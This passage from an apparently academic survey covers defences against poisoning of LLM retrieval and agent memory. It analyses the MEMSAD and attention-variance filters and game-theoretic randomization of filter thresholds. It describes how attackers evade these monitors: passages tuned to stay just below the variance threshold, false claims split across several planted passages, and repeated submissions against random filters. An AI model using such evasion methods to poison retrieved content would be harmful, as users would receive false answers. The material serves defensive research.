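MEMSAD treats an entry as suspicious if it closely matches past questions, but a close match also makes a genuine entry useful. Suppose office staff often ask their assistant for the guest Wi-Fi password. When the password changes, the note recording the new one will closely match those questions, so the filter may reject the note and leave the assistant with the old password.

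In the main tests, MEMSAD rejected none of the genuine entries, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.4% for the false positive rate. But the entries were synthetic, and many had little to do with the test questions. An appendix on the choice of calibration questions reports much higher rates with the same $\kappa$. When the calibration questions came from the right subject area, the filter rejected 9% of genuine entries in the AgentPoison test and 14% in the MINJA test. With random questions, it rejected 95%.

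The average rate also doesn't show which entries the filter rejects. If MEMSAD rejects 1% of a 1,000-entry memory, the agent loses the ten entries that best match what users have been asking. These could include all five that it would have retrieved for a common question. A more informative test would measure how many of the genuine entries in each question's top five the filter rejects, and how much less accurate the agent's answers become without them.

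## A filter that looks for passages with too much influence

MEMSAD scores an entry by its similarity to past questions before the agent stores it. A filter can also run after retrieval and estimate how much each document affects the answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) did this with the Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter), which they presented at ICML in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They reason that an attacker who controls only a few of the retrieved passages has to outweigh all the others, so those few must have an unusually large influence on the answer. They also defined a game for measuring how well an attack hides.

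### The distinguishability game

The game has an arbiter, an adversary and a defender. The arbiter picks a question and retrieves the top-$k$ passages from a clean corpus. The adversary, who knows the corpus, the retriever and the language model, writes passages that can fill at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the $k$ places. The arbiter then retrieves again from the poisoned corpus and gives the defender both sets in random order. The defender wins by identifying the poisoned set, and does not have to say which passages in it are poisoned.

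A defender who guesses wins half the time, so Choudhary and colleagues define the defender's advantage as

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\left|\Pr(\text{defender wins})-\tfrac12\right|.$$

An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage greater than $\tau$, and perfectly stealthy if $\tau=0$. For example, if some efficient defender wins 78% of the time, $\tau$ must be at least 0.28.

The definition fixes the attack and then considers every efficient defender, so the attacker in effect commits first, whereas in a Stackelberg game the designer does. In the earlier example with two detectors, neither writing style would count as stealthy, because one of the detectors always catches it, but a designer who has committed to detector A still misses everything in style B. Low stealth means only that some detector could catch the attack, and the designer may have installed a different one.

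The defender in this game also has more information than a real filter, which gets a single set of passages and no clean copy to compare it with. The attacker gets no reward for changing the answer, so a planted passage that only repeated genuine information could be very stealthy and achieve nothing. Choudhary and colleagues therefore measure their defender's win rate only on attacks that had already fooled an undefended system.

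### Why a few passages need unusual influence

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model takes a weighted vote among $k$ passages, of which $m$ are planted. To win, the planted passages need more than half of the total weight, so each must have, on average, more than $(k-m)/m$ times the weight of a genuine passage. This ratio is 9 when one passage in ten is planted, but only 1.5 when four are. When five are planted, they can win with only slightly more weight than the genuine passages.

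Language models do not vote like this, and nobody can observe a passage's influence directly, so the AV Filter uses attention as a substitute. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a model gives the earlier tokens attention weights that determine how much it draws on each one. In a successful attack, a few words that carry the false answer tend to receive a lot of attention.

Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that attention measures causal influence. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention to trace bad answers to the passages that caused them. They found that attention was noisy, with much of it falling on a few tokens such as full stops. Even if a successful attack needs concentrated influence, it may not need equally concentrated attention, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

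### Scoring and removing passages

The filter first averages the attention weights over all the model's layers and attention heads, the units that compute them. Let $A_{ij}$ be the average attention from token $i$ of the answer to token $j$ of the input. The raw score of passage $z_t$ adds up the attention to its $\alpha$ most-attended tokens, and the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS) expresses this as a percentage of the total for all $k$ passages:

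$$s_t=\sum_i\ \sum_{j\in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)}A_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{NPAS}_t=100\times\frac{s_t}{s_1+\dots+s_k}.$$

Counting only the top 5 or 10 tokens prevents long passages from scoring highly just because of their length. The authors also tested a version that counts every token.

Models give slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt, so the filter first sorts the passages by attention to reduce this effect. It then computes the variance of the scores. If the variance exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage and recomputes the scores. It stops when the variance is at most $\delta$ or when it has removed a share $\epsilon$ of the passages.

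Suppose one planted passage among ten scores 28 and the nine genuine ones score 8 each. The mean is 10, so the variance is

$$\frac{(28-10)^2+9\,(8-10)^2}{10}=36.$$

The authors set $\delta$ at 26.2, one standard deviation above the average variance in clean retrievals for one dataset and model. The filter therefore removes the planted passage, after which the other nine score about 11 each. If the planted passage had scored 24 and the others had shared the rest equally, the variance would have been about 22 and the filter would have kept the passage.

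The limit on removals is the designer's guess at the poison budget. In the main tests, the filter could remove one passage in ten, and the attacker had planted exactly one. With this setting, if the attacker plants two passages, at least one of them survives.

### Accuracy and attack success

Choudhary and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four small open models, all well behind the models of late 2026. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, the news questions of RealtimeQA, a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several passages. GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so they used those of the open model Mistral 7B. They placed each planted passage directly among the retrieved ones, so the attack success rates below are for final answers, given that the planted passage has been retrieved.

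A defender who picked the set with the higher variance won the distinguishability game 78% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 41%, which is worse than guessing, to 99%.

The next table compares the filter, counting all tokens, with the keyword version of RobustRAG, an earlier defence that has the model answer from each passage separately. The figures are averages over the five models and three of the datasets, excluding HotpotQA. The attack figures are also averaged over two attacks, PoisonedRAG and one that plants a direct instruction.

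| | No defence | RobustRAG (keyword) | AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 62.5% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 42.4% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| Attack success | 26.4% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

The AV Filter preserves more accuracy than RobustRAG but stops fewer attacks. The authors report a lower average attack success rate for the filter, 5.8%, but their results produce that figure only if one picks the best of the three token settings separately for each model, dataset and attack. A designer has to choose one setting in advance, and the average for any single setting is between 7.0% and 8.3%.

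The token setting also affects the comparison on HotpotQA, where answering from each passage separately works badly. With the best setting, the AV Filter had lower attack success than RobustRAG in all six comparisons, but when it counted all tokens, it did worse in three of them. Using the AV Filter first and then RobustRAG reduced attack success to an average of 1.2% on the other three datasets.

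### Attacks written to evade the filter

The authors then took the follower's role. They kept the filter unchanged and repeatedly rewrote a planted passage to make the false answer more likely while lowering the variance of the attention scores. This attacker could see the model's internals and the exact genuine passages the system would retrieve.

Success rates averaged 22% over twelve combinations of model, dataset and method, and ranged from 10% to 35%. Each combination had only 20 questions, so a measured rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. The authors favoured questions on which an ordinary attack had already worked, so the rate for all questions may be lower. But they stopped after 100 rounds of rewriting, and a better search might have found more successful passages.

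Each question took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours on average, roughly a thousand times as long as an ordinary attack. That seriously hinders an attacker who wants to poison thousands of answers, but much less so one who wants to change a single valuable answer. The conference's lay summary of *Through the Stealth Lens* concludes that "cheap, effective attacks remain detectable".

### What the threshold lets an attacker do

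The filter limits how much attention planted passages can attract without triggering a removal. Suppose $m$ of ten passages are planted and together hold $I$ percent of the attention. For a given $I$, the variance is lowest when the planted passages share it equally and the genuine passages share the rest equally. The variance is then $(I-10m)^2/\big(m(10-m)\big)$, so the attacker can avoid a removal only if

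$$I\le 10m+\sqrt{\delta\,m\,(10-m)}.$$

In Stackelberg terms, the designer commits to a threshold $\delta$, and the attacker looks for the documents most likely to change the answer while staying within it. Lowering the threshold restricts the attacker more but also removes more genuine passages. The table combines the formula with the false alarms that Choudhary and colleagues measured, averaged over two models and three datasets.

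| Threshold $\delta$ | Most attention for 1 planted passage | For 2 | For 3 | For 5 | Clean retrievals that lose a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29% | 45% | 59% | 82% | 17% |
| 26.2 | 25% | 40% | 53% | 76% | 24% |
| 10 | 19% | 33% | 44% | 66% | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 26.2 to 10 reduces the attention on an attacker's single passage by 6 percentage points, but the attacker gains 14 points by planting a second passage. With the authors' threshold, three planted passages can hold more than half of the attention, enough to win the simplified weighted vote.

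The formula limits only attention, so it guarantees nothing about answers. In the authors' adaptive attacks, a single passage sometimes changed the answer, presumably with no more than about a quarter of the attention. An attacker who finds wording that has more influence for the same attention can affect the answer more than the designer intended.

Choudhary and colleagues found that attack success changed little as they varied the threshold from 10 to 40. However, they used existing attacks, which are not designed to stay just below the threshold, so the threshold could matter more against an attacker's best response.

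### Influence spread over several passages

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the AV Filter against an attack that divides a false claim between two passages. Each looks harmless alone, but a model that reads both infers the attacker's answer. With two planted passages among ten and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, the attack succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions and 75.3% of HotpotQA questions with the filter, compared with 88.0% and 90.3% without it. The attacker needed about 42 calls to the target model per question and no access to its internals. This takes far fewer resources than the attacks Choudhary and colleagues built, and it contradicts the claim in their lay summary.

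Models that reason better may be more vulnerable to this attack. Without a defence, the same attack succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions with Gemini but only 46.0% with the much smaller Llama 2 7B, which often failed to connect the two passages.

Planting several passages that support the same answer also weakens the signal. Wang and colleagues showed that if the attention mechanism treats $m$ tokens identically, none can receive more than $1/m$ of the attention. They also found that the highest attention on any planted token fell as they added planted texts. They therefore measure attention in many random subsets of the passages and average the results, because a small subset is likely to contain fewer competing planted texts. Unlike a mixed strategy, this randomness doesn't rely on hiding anything from the attacker, but each subset requires an extra run of the model.

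The AV Filter assumes that poison makes up less than half of what the system retrieves. If PoisonedRAG's five planted texts fill a top-five list, their scores can be nearly equal, and the filter has no outlier to remove. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that attacks which poison most of the results are impractical against web search. Such attacks are easier on subjects that few genuine pages cover.

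Detectors that use other signals can fail in the same way. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested one that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one retrieved passage was planted, but none when five were planted. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) spread support for a false answer over passages in varied styles, but did not test the AV Filter.

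A designer can instead treat repetition as suspicious. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, which looks for influential words that recur in several retrieved documents. With five planted documents per question, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks at a setting that also flagged 13% of clean retrievals.

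### When one genuine passage holds the answer

The AV Filter also assumes that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. Web searches often return several such passages, but a company's records may describe its parental leave policy on a single page. The model then draws mainly on that page. If the page receives 30% of the attention and nine other passages share the rest equally, the variance is 44 and the filter removes the page.

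Even with web results, the filter removed a genuine passage from 36% of clean retrievals for Natural Questions, with both models the authors checked. Accuracy fell by only four or five percentage points, presumably because the remaining passages usually contained the same answer. The authors did not report separate results for questions with a single source, where removing a passage would do the most damage. They did publish a false alarm rate for the threshold they used, which *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found was missing from 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences.

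TRACE raises more false alarms in the opposite case, when several genuine passages agree. On 17 questions with at least three passages supporting the correct answer, its false alarm rate rose from 13% to 39%. A designer who ran both filters would therefore risk rejecting genuine answers whether they rest on one decisive passage or on several that agree.

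## Randomizing the strictness of a filter

An attacker who knows the fixed threshold in MEMSAD or the AV Filter can write a document that scores just below it. If the designer secretly drew the threshold at random, the attacker would have to choose between a document that evades only the lenient settings and a weaker one that evades them all. Designers can also randomize which documents they inspect, how they rank them, or which passages the model reads together, but those methods work differently. Most of the theory on random thresholds comes from spam filtering, intrusion detection and image recognition, and this section relies on worked examples to apply it to retrieval.

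### A strong poison and a mild one

Suppose a filter has a lenient and a strict setting, and the attacker can submit one document. A strong poison, which states the false claim outright, gains the attacker 1 under the lenient setting and nothing under the strict one. A mild poison hedges the claim, so it passes under both settings but changes fewer answers and gains only 0.4. The designer loses what the attacker gains, plus 0.3 when the filter is strict because it also rejects some genuine documents. The table gives the designer's total loss.

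| | Strong poison | Mild poison |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 1 | 0.4 |
| Strict filter | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the filter is always lenient, the attacker sends the strong poison and the designer loses 1. If it is always strict, the attacker sends the mild one and the designer loses 0.7.

Now let the filter be strict with probability $q$, which the attacker knows. The strong poison gains $1-q$ on average, so the designer loses

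$$L(q)=\max(1-q,\;0.4)+0.3q.$$

This falls until $q=0.6$ and then rises. At $q=0.6$ the designer loses $0.4+0.18=0.58$, which is less than under either fixed setting.

Making the filter strict 60% of the time is enough, because the attacker then gains no more on average from the strong poison than from the mild one and has no reason to risk it. Making it strict more often cannot reduce the harm further, since the mild poison passes even the strict filter. It only removes more genuine documents, and going from 60% to 100% would add 0.12 to the loss.

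The best probability of being strict depends on the attacker's payoffs and hardly at all on the loss that strictness itself causes. If that loss were 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.3, the designer should still be strict 60% of the time. The designer would do better to stay lenient only if the loss were more than 1. A designer who is unsure of the attacker's payoffs should lean towards strictness, because each percentage point below 60% adds 0.007 to the total loss, while each point above it adds only 0.003.

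The loss caused by strictness does not depend on what the attacker plants, so the designer would also lose 0.58 if both sides moved at once. At that mixed equilibrium, the attacker would send the strong poison 30% of the time, which is the loss caused by strictness (0.3) divided by the harm it prevents (1). *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) derives the same rule for a designer who can only switch a defence on or off.

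### Many thresholds and a penalty for getting caught

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) is the best-known Stackelberg treatment of random thresholds. An operating point is a threshold and the detection and false positive rates it produces. In the paper's running example, an attacker chooses how many passwords to guess per second on a server, and the defender chooses how many login attempts trigger an inspection. A low threshold catches slower attacks but also flags users who have forgotten their passwords.

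In their model, an undetected attack of strength $t$ earns the attacker $r(t)$, and a detected one incurs a penalty $\pi$. Let $D(t)$ be the probability that the threshold is strict enough to catch the attack. The attacker expects

$$\big(1-D(t)\big)\,r(t)-D(t)\,\pi.$$

Suppose the attacker could also earn $v$ from an attack too weak for any threshold to catch. The stronger attack is then no more attractive if

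$$D(t)\ \ge\ \frac{r(t)-v}{r(t)+\pi}.$$

For the strong poison, $r=1$, $v=0.4$ and $\pi=0$, which gives the 60% found above. If getting caught reduced the attacker's payoff by 1, the filter would need to be strict only 30% of the time, and the designer's loss would fall to 0.49. The designer should make the filter strict slightly more often than that, because at exactly 30% the attacker is indifferent, and choosing the strong poison would raise the loss to 0.79.

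Lisý and colleagues computed equilibria for detectors from a real intrusion detection system, with a penalty of 2 and a maximum reward of 10. In the Stackelberg equilibrium they describe, the defender used the threshold with the lowest everyday cost about 54% of the time and stricter ones otherwise. The attacker responded with attacks less than half as strong as those against the best fixed threshold. Across 34 further detectors, randomizing reduced the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20%, averaging 15%. The average reduction was only 9% when both sides moved simultaneously, so announcing the policy helped the defender, as it can when the attacker faces a penalty.

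Lisý and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy sometimes needs infinitely many thresholds, though in practice a few are usually enough. In the example from their proof, the defender's loss is 1 with the best fixed threshold, 0.80 with the best mixture of the strictest threshold and the lowest-loss one, and 0.78 with the optimal mixture.

The intrusion detector's strict settings would be hard to use in retrieval. About one time in seven, the defender used a threshold that flagged nearly 80% of legitimate activity. In intrusion detection, a false alarm means someone has to check a harmless login, but a retrieval filter that rejected 80% of genuine documents would leave many questions unanswered. A designer would therefore have to draw thresholds from a narrower range.

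The score to which the filter applies its threshold also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) concludes that the defender must randomize, and should randomize only among thresholds on how much the attacker would gain from an input. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar result for a defender who is uncertain about the attacker. The AV Filter comes closer to this advice than MEMSAD does, because a passage's influence on the answer is a better guide to the attacker's gain than its similarity to past questions.

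Poisoned training data leads to a similar game. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a filter that removes data points too far from the centre of the data. Points farther out do more damage but are easier to remove. They showed that an equilibrium with a fixed radius is very unlikely to exist, because the attacker would place every point just inside that radius and the defender would then want to shrink it. In the mixed equilibrium, a point's damage multiplied by its chance of surviving the filter is the same at each radius. The two poisons satisfy the same condition at $q=0.6$.

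Ou and Samavi tested this on a spam classifier, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. When the filter used one of two radii with nearly equal probability, removing either 5.8% or 15.7% of the data, the classifier was 85.6% accurate. Adding a third radius raised accuracy only to 86.1%.

### Filters that make the same mistakes

A designer can also switch at random between two different filters. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, considered two classifiers that disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. The defender uses the first with probability $p$, and the attacker picks one of them and finds an input that evades it. If the defender happens to use the other classifier, they assume that the attack still succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$. An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

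$$p+(1-p)(1-\Delta)=1-\Delta+p\Delta,$$

and an attack on the second with probability $1-p\Delta$. The defender does best with $p=\tfrac12$, however accurate either classifier is, and the attacker then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$.

The earlier example with two detectors and a coin is the extreme case, because the detectors disagree about every planted document, so $\Delta=1$ and the attacker succeeds half the time. Most pairs of good classifiers disagree far less. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%, and switching between them can reduce the attacker's success only from 100% to 95%. Vorobeychik and Li note the odd implication that more accurate classifiers do worse after such an attack, though they do not recommend choosing inaccurate ones.

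That pessimistic conclusion assumes that the classifiers disagree as often about attacks as about ordinary inputs. Two retrieval filters that use different signals, such as writing style and influence on the answer, might agree about nearly all genuine documents but disagree about many planted ones. A designer should therefore measure disagreement on planted documents, including ones written to evade each filter. If the attacker finds a document that evades both filters, Vorobeychik and Li note that the attack succeeds no matter how often the designer uses each one.

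Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without targeting any one of them, should usually use the more accurate classifier all the time rather than randomize. In retrieval, a network of sites publishing thousands of junk pages is closer to an indiscriminate attacker, while someone who wants to change the answer to one valuable question is closer to a targeted one.

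### What a false-alarm budget buys

In the strong-and-mild example, the designer incurs a penalty for losing genuine documents. An organisation may instead limit the average false positive rate to $B$. If the strict setting rejects 10% of genuine documents and the lenient one rejects none, the filter can be strict with probability up to $B/10\%$.

| Allowed average false positive rate | Attacker's gain with one fixed setting | Attacker's gain with a random setting |
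|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a fixed setting, the designer has to stay lenient until the false-alarm budget reaches 10%. With randomizing, each percentage point of budget up to 6% reduces the attacker's gain by 0.1, and false alarms beyond 6% do not reduce it further. This works only if the budget applies to the average false-alarm rate. If the organisation must stay below 6% on every day or for every question, it can never use the strict setting.

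*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* criticizes earlier work for ignoring such operational limits and allowing only deterministic decisions. It separates learning what attackers prefer from deciding how to act on a score. The second step can enforce a limit and randomize the decisions.

An attacker responds differently to a random mixture of two thresholds with an average false positive rate of 5% than to a single intermediate threshold with the same rate. Lisý and colleagues explain that the attacker would aim just below the intermediate threshold if it were used alone, but just below one of the two thresholds if they were mixed. The average detection rate on old attacks therefore doesn't show which policy is better.

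A designer can also accept more false alarms for some targets than for others. *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) models an organisation that sets a separate email filter for each employee. The organisation moves first, and the attacker then sends malicious emails to at most $A$ employees. If the filter misses a malicious email to employee $u$ with probability $f_u$, and a delivered malicious email does expected damage $L_u$, the attacker picks the $A$ employees with the highest $f_uL_u$.

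The organisation's loss is

$$\sum_{u\in A^*} f_uL_u+\sum_u\big(f_uN_u+FP(f_u)\,C_u\big),$$

where $A^*$ is the set of employees the attacker picks, $N_u$ is the damage from ordinary malicious email, $FP(f_u)$ is the false positive rate that comes with $f_u$, and $C_u$ is the cost of blocking genuine email. False alarms thus have a price for each employee, with no overall limit. The main result is that the best policy brings many employees to the same value of $f_uL_u$, so that the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. The exceptions are targets worth attacking even after the best filtering for them, and employees whose ordinary filter already makes them unattractive.

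In retrieval, the targets could be questions. Suppose a false answer about a drug dose does 10 units of damage and one about opening hours does 2. If the filter misses 10% of poison about doses and 50% about opening hours, the attacker's expected gain is 1 either way. Making the filter stricter only for opening hours would lead the attacker to target doses instead.

Laszka and colleagues tested their method with 31 simulated employees and email classifiers trained on two public datasets. The method led to a lower loss than either of two uniform thresholds for every number of targets they tried. One threshold was chosen for an attacker who picks employees at random, and the other for an attacker who always picks the most valuable employees.

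Each employee's threshold is fixed, but whether a malicious email passes still acts like a random draw with probability $f_u$, because the attacker in the model cannot adjust an email to get a particular score. An attacker who can run a copy of the filter would know in advance whether the email will pass, so a 10% chance of passing would become 0 or 1. The designer could restore some uncertainty by randomizing the threshold.

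### Attackers who can try again

The strong-and-mild example allowed only one attempt. Now suppose the attacker can submit the strong poison five times, the filter draws a new setting each time, and one success is enough. At least one attempt meets the lenient setting with probability

$$1-0.6^5\approx0.92.$$

Adding the 0.18 loss from strictness brings the designer's total loss to $0.92+0.18=1.10$. This is worse than always being strict (0.70) or always being lenient (1.00), because the designer incurs the loss from strictness most of the time and gets almost no protection from it. A study that submitted each strong poison only once would report a 40% attack success rate against the same filter.

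In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the advantage attackers gain by retrying against a random defence the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. They tested a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It became less robust as the attacker repeated the same image if each attempt used fresh noise, but not if every attempt reused the same noise. The difference remained with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number in the original defence.

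Lucas and colleagues also fixed the randomness in three image defences and attacked them with full knowledge of the models. Two stayed about as robust as before, though one of them, which votes over noisy copies of an image, needed at least five copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses another model to remove it. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, since it also makes defences harder to test. The DiffPure result supports that advice less than the other two do, because removing the randomness lowered its accuracy by 21 percentage points.

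A retrieval designer could secretly draw the filter's strictness once per source or period, so that resubmitting a document leads to the same decision. But the attacker can then infer from a rejection that the filter is strict and switch to the mild poison. The strong poison succeeds 40% of the time and the mild one yields 0.4 in the remaining cases, so the attacker gains $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$ on average. The table compares the possibilities.

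| Filter | Attacker's attempts | Attacker's gain | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict 60% of the time | One | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Strict 60%, new draw each time | Strong poison five times | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Strict 60%, one hidden draw | Strong poison five times | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Strict 60%, one hidden draw | Strong poison, then mild if rejected | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Always strict | Any number | 0.40 | 0.70 |

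An attacker who can switch does as well as one who sees the draw in advance. For this reason, *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) treats responding to the probabilities and responding to the revealed draw as separate models. When the attacker responds to the revealed draw, the designer's loss is $1-0.3q$, which is lowest at $q=1$, so the filter should always be strict.

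A hidden draw per source therefore helps only if the system penalizes a source for a rejected document. If the system blocks a source after its first rejection, the attacker once again has to choose between the two poisons, and the loss returns to 0.58. If new accounts are free, each one gets a new draw, and the attacker is back to five attempts or more. With one draw per period, the attacker can wait for a lenient period, so the system would also need to screen stored documents again after each draw.

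*Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) extends the spear-phishing model to attackers who can see that an email was blocked and send another. If a delivered email is worth $w$ to the attacker on average, each attempt costs $c$, and a malicious email passes the filter with probability $x$, attacking is worthwhile when $xw>c$. In that case the attacker keeps sending until an email gets through, so the filter no longer affects the chance of success. With $w=100$ and $c=5$, a filter that blocks 94% of malicious emails gives no protection from this attacker, while one that blocks 96% deters the attack.

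In the strong-and-mild example, an attacker who resubmits the strong poison until it passes needs $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average. If each attempt reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1, the attacker prefers the mild poison once the filter is strict about 86% of the time. The designer then loses 0.66, slightly less than the 0.70 from a filter that is always strict. Without this penalty per attempt, the advantage disappears.

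### Strictness that depends on past behaviour

A designer can also deter strong attacks by making the filter stricter after them. In *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024) modelled data that arrives in rounds. The collector trims values above a chosen percentile, and the attacker knows the threshold from the previous round. Fu and colleagues call this a Stackelberg game, but the threshold is set from past data by a fixed rule, not a random draw.

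Under the "tit-for-tat" rule, the collector stays lenient until the data look too poor, then becomes permanently strict. The "elastic" rule moves the next threshold in proportion to how extreme the last planted values were, so a false alarm has a smaller effect.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the attacker values future rounds. Let $d$ be the weight the attacker gives to the next round relative to the current one, and $p$ the probability that a violation goes unnoticed. Fu and colleagues show that the attacker complies with tit-for-tat if doing so sacrifices less than a share

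$$\frac{d-dp}{1-dp}$$

of the gain per round. With $d=0.9$ and half of all violations unnoticed, the attacker would accept a sacrifice of up to 82%. If 90% go unnoticed, the figure falls to 47%. An attacker with a throwaway account has no future to lose, so $d=0$ and the threat does nothing.

In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on a small dataset with an attack ratio of 40%. It was 96.8% accurate with clean data and 95.5% accurate with poisoned data and no defence. When the attacker stayed just below a fixed threshold, accuracy was 94.9%, which is worse than with no defence. Tit-for-tat gave 96.1%, and the two elastic versions gave 95.6% and 95.7%. The differences are small, and the attacker in these tests followed a set rule instead of searching for the best response. For retrieval, the approach would suit regular contributors to a company wiki much better than anonymous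 web pages.

### When a random filter beats every fixed one

Mathematical results on randomized classifiers seem to contradict one another. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one with a better worst-case score. In a small illustration, an attacker could change the classification of 8 points. Training the classifier on attacked examples reduced this to 7, and mixing two classifiers reduced the average to 6.5. But *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when there are only two classes, as in a filter that accepts or rejects documents, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

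The two theorems assume different attackers. In the 2020 result, the attacker is penalized for altering inputs, so some successful attacks are worth more than others. The 2023 result counts every error equally. Randomizing helped in the strong-and-mild example because the attacker had to weaken the poison to evade the strict setting. If the mild poison gained the attacker as much as the strong one, the attacker would always send the mild one and a random threshold would achieve nothing.

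In the example with two detectors and a coin, a fixed filter that ran both detectors on every document would be better than the randomized one, but the system has the resources to run only one detector per document. A randomized filter can therefore be the best choice within those limits, even when a better fixed filter exists outside them.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes randomness by drawing many settings in advance and always following the majority. The resulting deterministic classifier has an adversarial loss closely related to the original's, but the two can differ enough to matter here. If a filter is strict in 60% of draws, the majority of a large sample is strict, so the filter would always be strict and the designer would lose 0.70 instead of 0.58.

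Finding a good mixture is also harder than proving that one exists. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that later attacks showed that earlier random mixtures of classifiers were more vulnerable than their designers had claimed. It derives conditions under which such mixtures help and gives a method for training them. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) finds that randomization can matter much more when there are many classes. This may apply to a system choosing among many possible answers, but not to a filter deciding whether to admit a document.

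Randomizing a retrieval filter's strictness helps the designer if stricter settings force the attacker to write documents that do less harm, and if no practical fixed filter does better. The attacker must also be unable to learn the selected setting before choosing a document, and the consequences of rejection must be severe enough to discourage another attempt.

MEMSAD may fail the first condition over a narrow range of thresholds, because a few synonyms lowered an entry's score without making the agent less likely to retrieve it. The AV Filter is more promising, because a stricter threshold limits the attention a planted passage can attract and could make the passage less persuasive. To choose the probabilities, a designer would need to write new attacks for each threshold and measure how often those attacks change the answer.

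## Spending a limited inspection budget across a document collection

A random threshold is practical only if the filter can score every document. Some checks, such as having an expert compare a document's claims with official sources, cost too much to run on every document. The designer then has to choose which parts of the corpus to check, and an attacker who knows the choice will plant documents elsewhere. Police forces have the same problem with patrols, and most of the theory comes from work on protecting airports and flights. The worked examples below apply this theory to retrieval from a corpus with three topics.

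### Patrols, targets and coverage

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and several inbound roads, and its police cannot watch all of them at once. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has randomized the airport's road checkpoints and dog patrols since August 2007. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. A related program, IRIS, went into limited use in October 2009 to assign US air marshals to flights.

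Both programs solve a security game, in which a defender has too few patrols to cover every target. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be covered, but not where the patrols are today, and picks one target to attack. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is covered when attacked and one for each if it is not. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which an attack on an uncovered target gives the attacker 30 and the defender −20, while an attack on a covered one gives the attacker −10 and the defender 5. If the defender covers this target with probability $c$, the attacker's expected payoff is $30-40c$, so covering it more than 75% of the time makes an attack unprofitable.

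The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is covered. With 10 patrols and 100 targets, the defender therefore only needs to choose 100 coverage probabilities, one for each target, instead of a probability for each of the about 17 trillion possible assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that a random patrol schedule can always achieve the chosen probabilities, provided that any patrol can cover any target.

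Their fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, starts with the target that would give the attacker most if uncovered. It raises that target's coverage until the attacker would do equally well at the second most attractive target. It then raises the coverage of both, keeping the attacker indifferent between them, until a third target becomes equally attractive, and so on. If target $t$ gives the attacker $G_t$ when uncovered and $H_t$ when covered, the coverage that brings the attacker's expected payoff down to $x$ is

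$$c_t=\frac{G_t-x}{G_t-H_t}.$$

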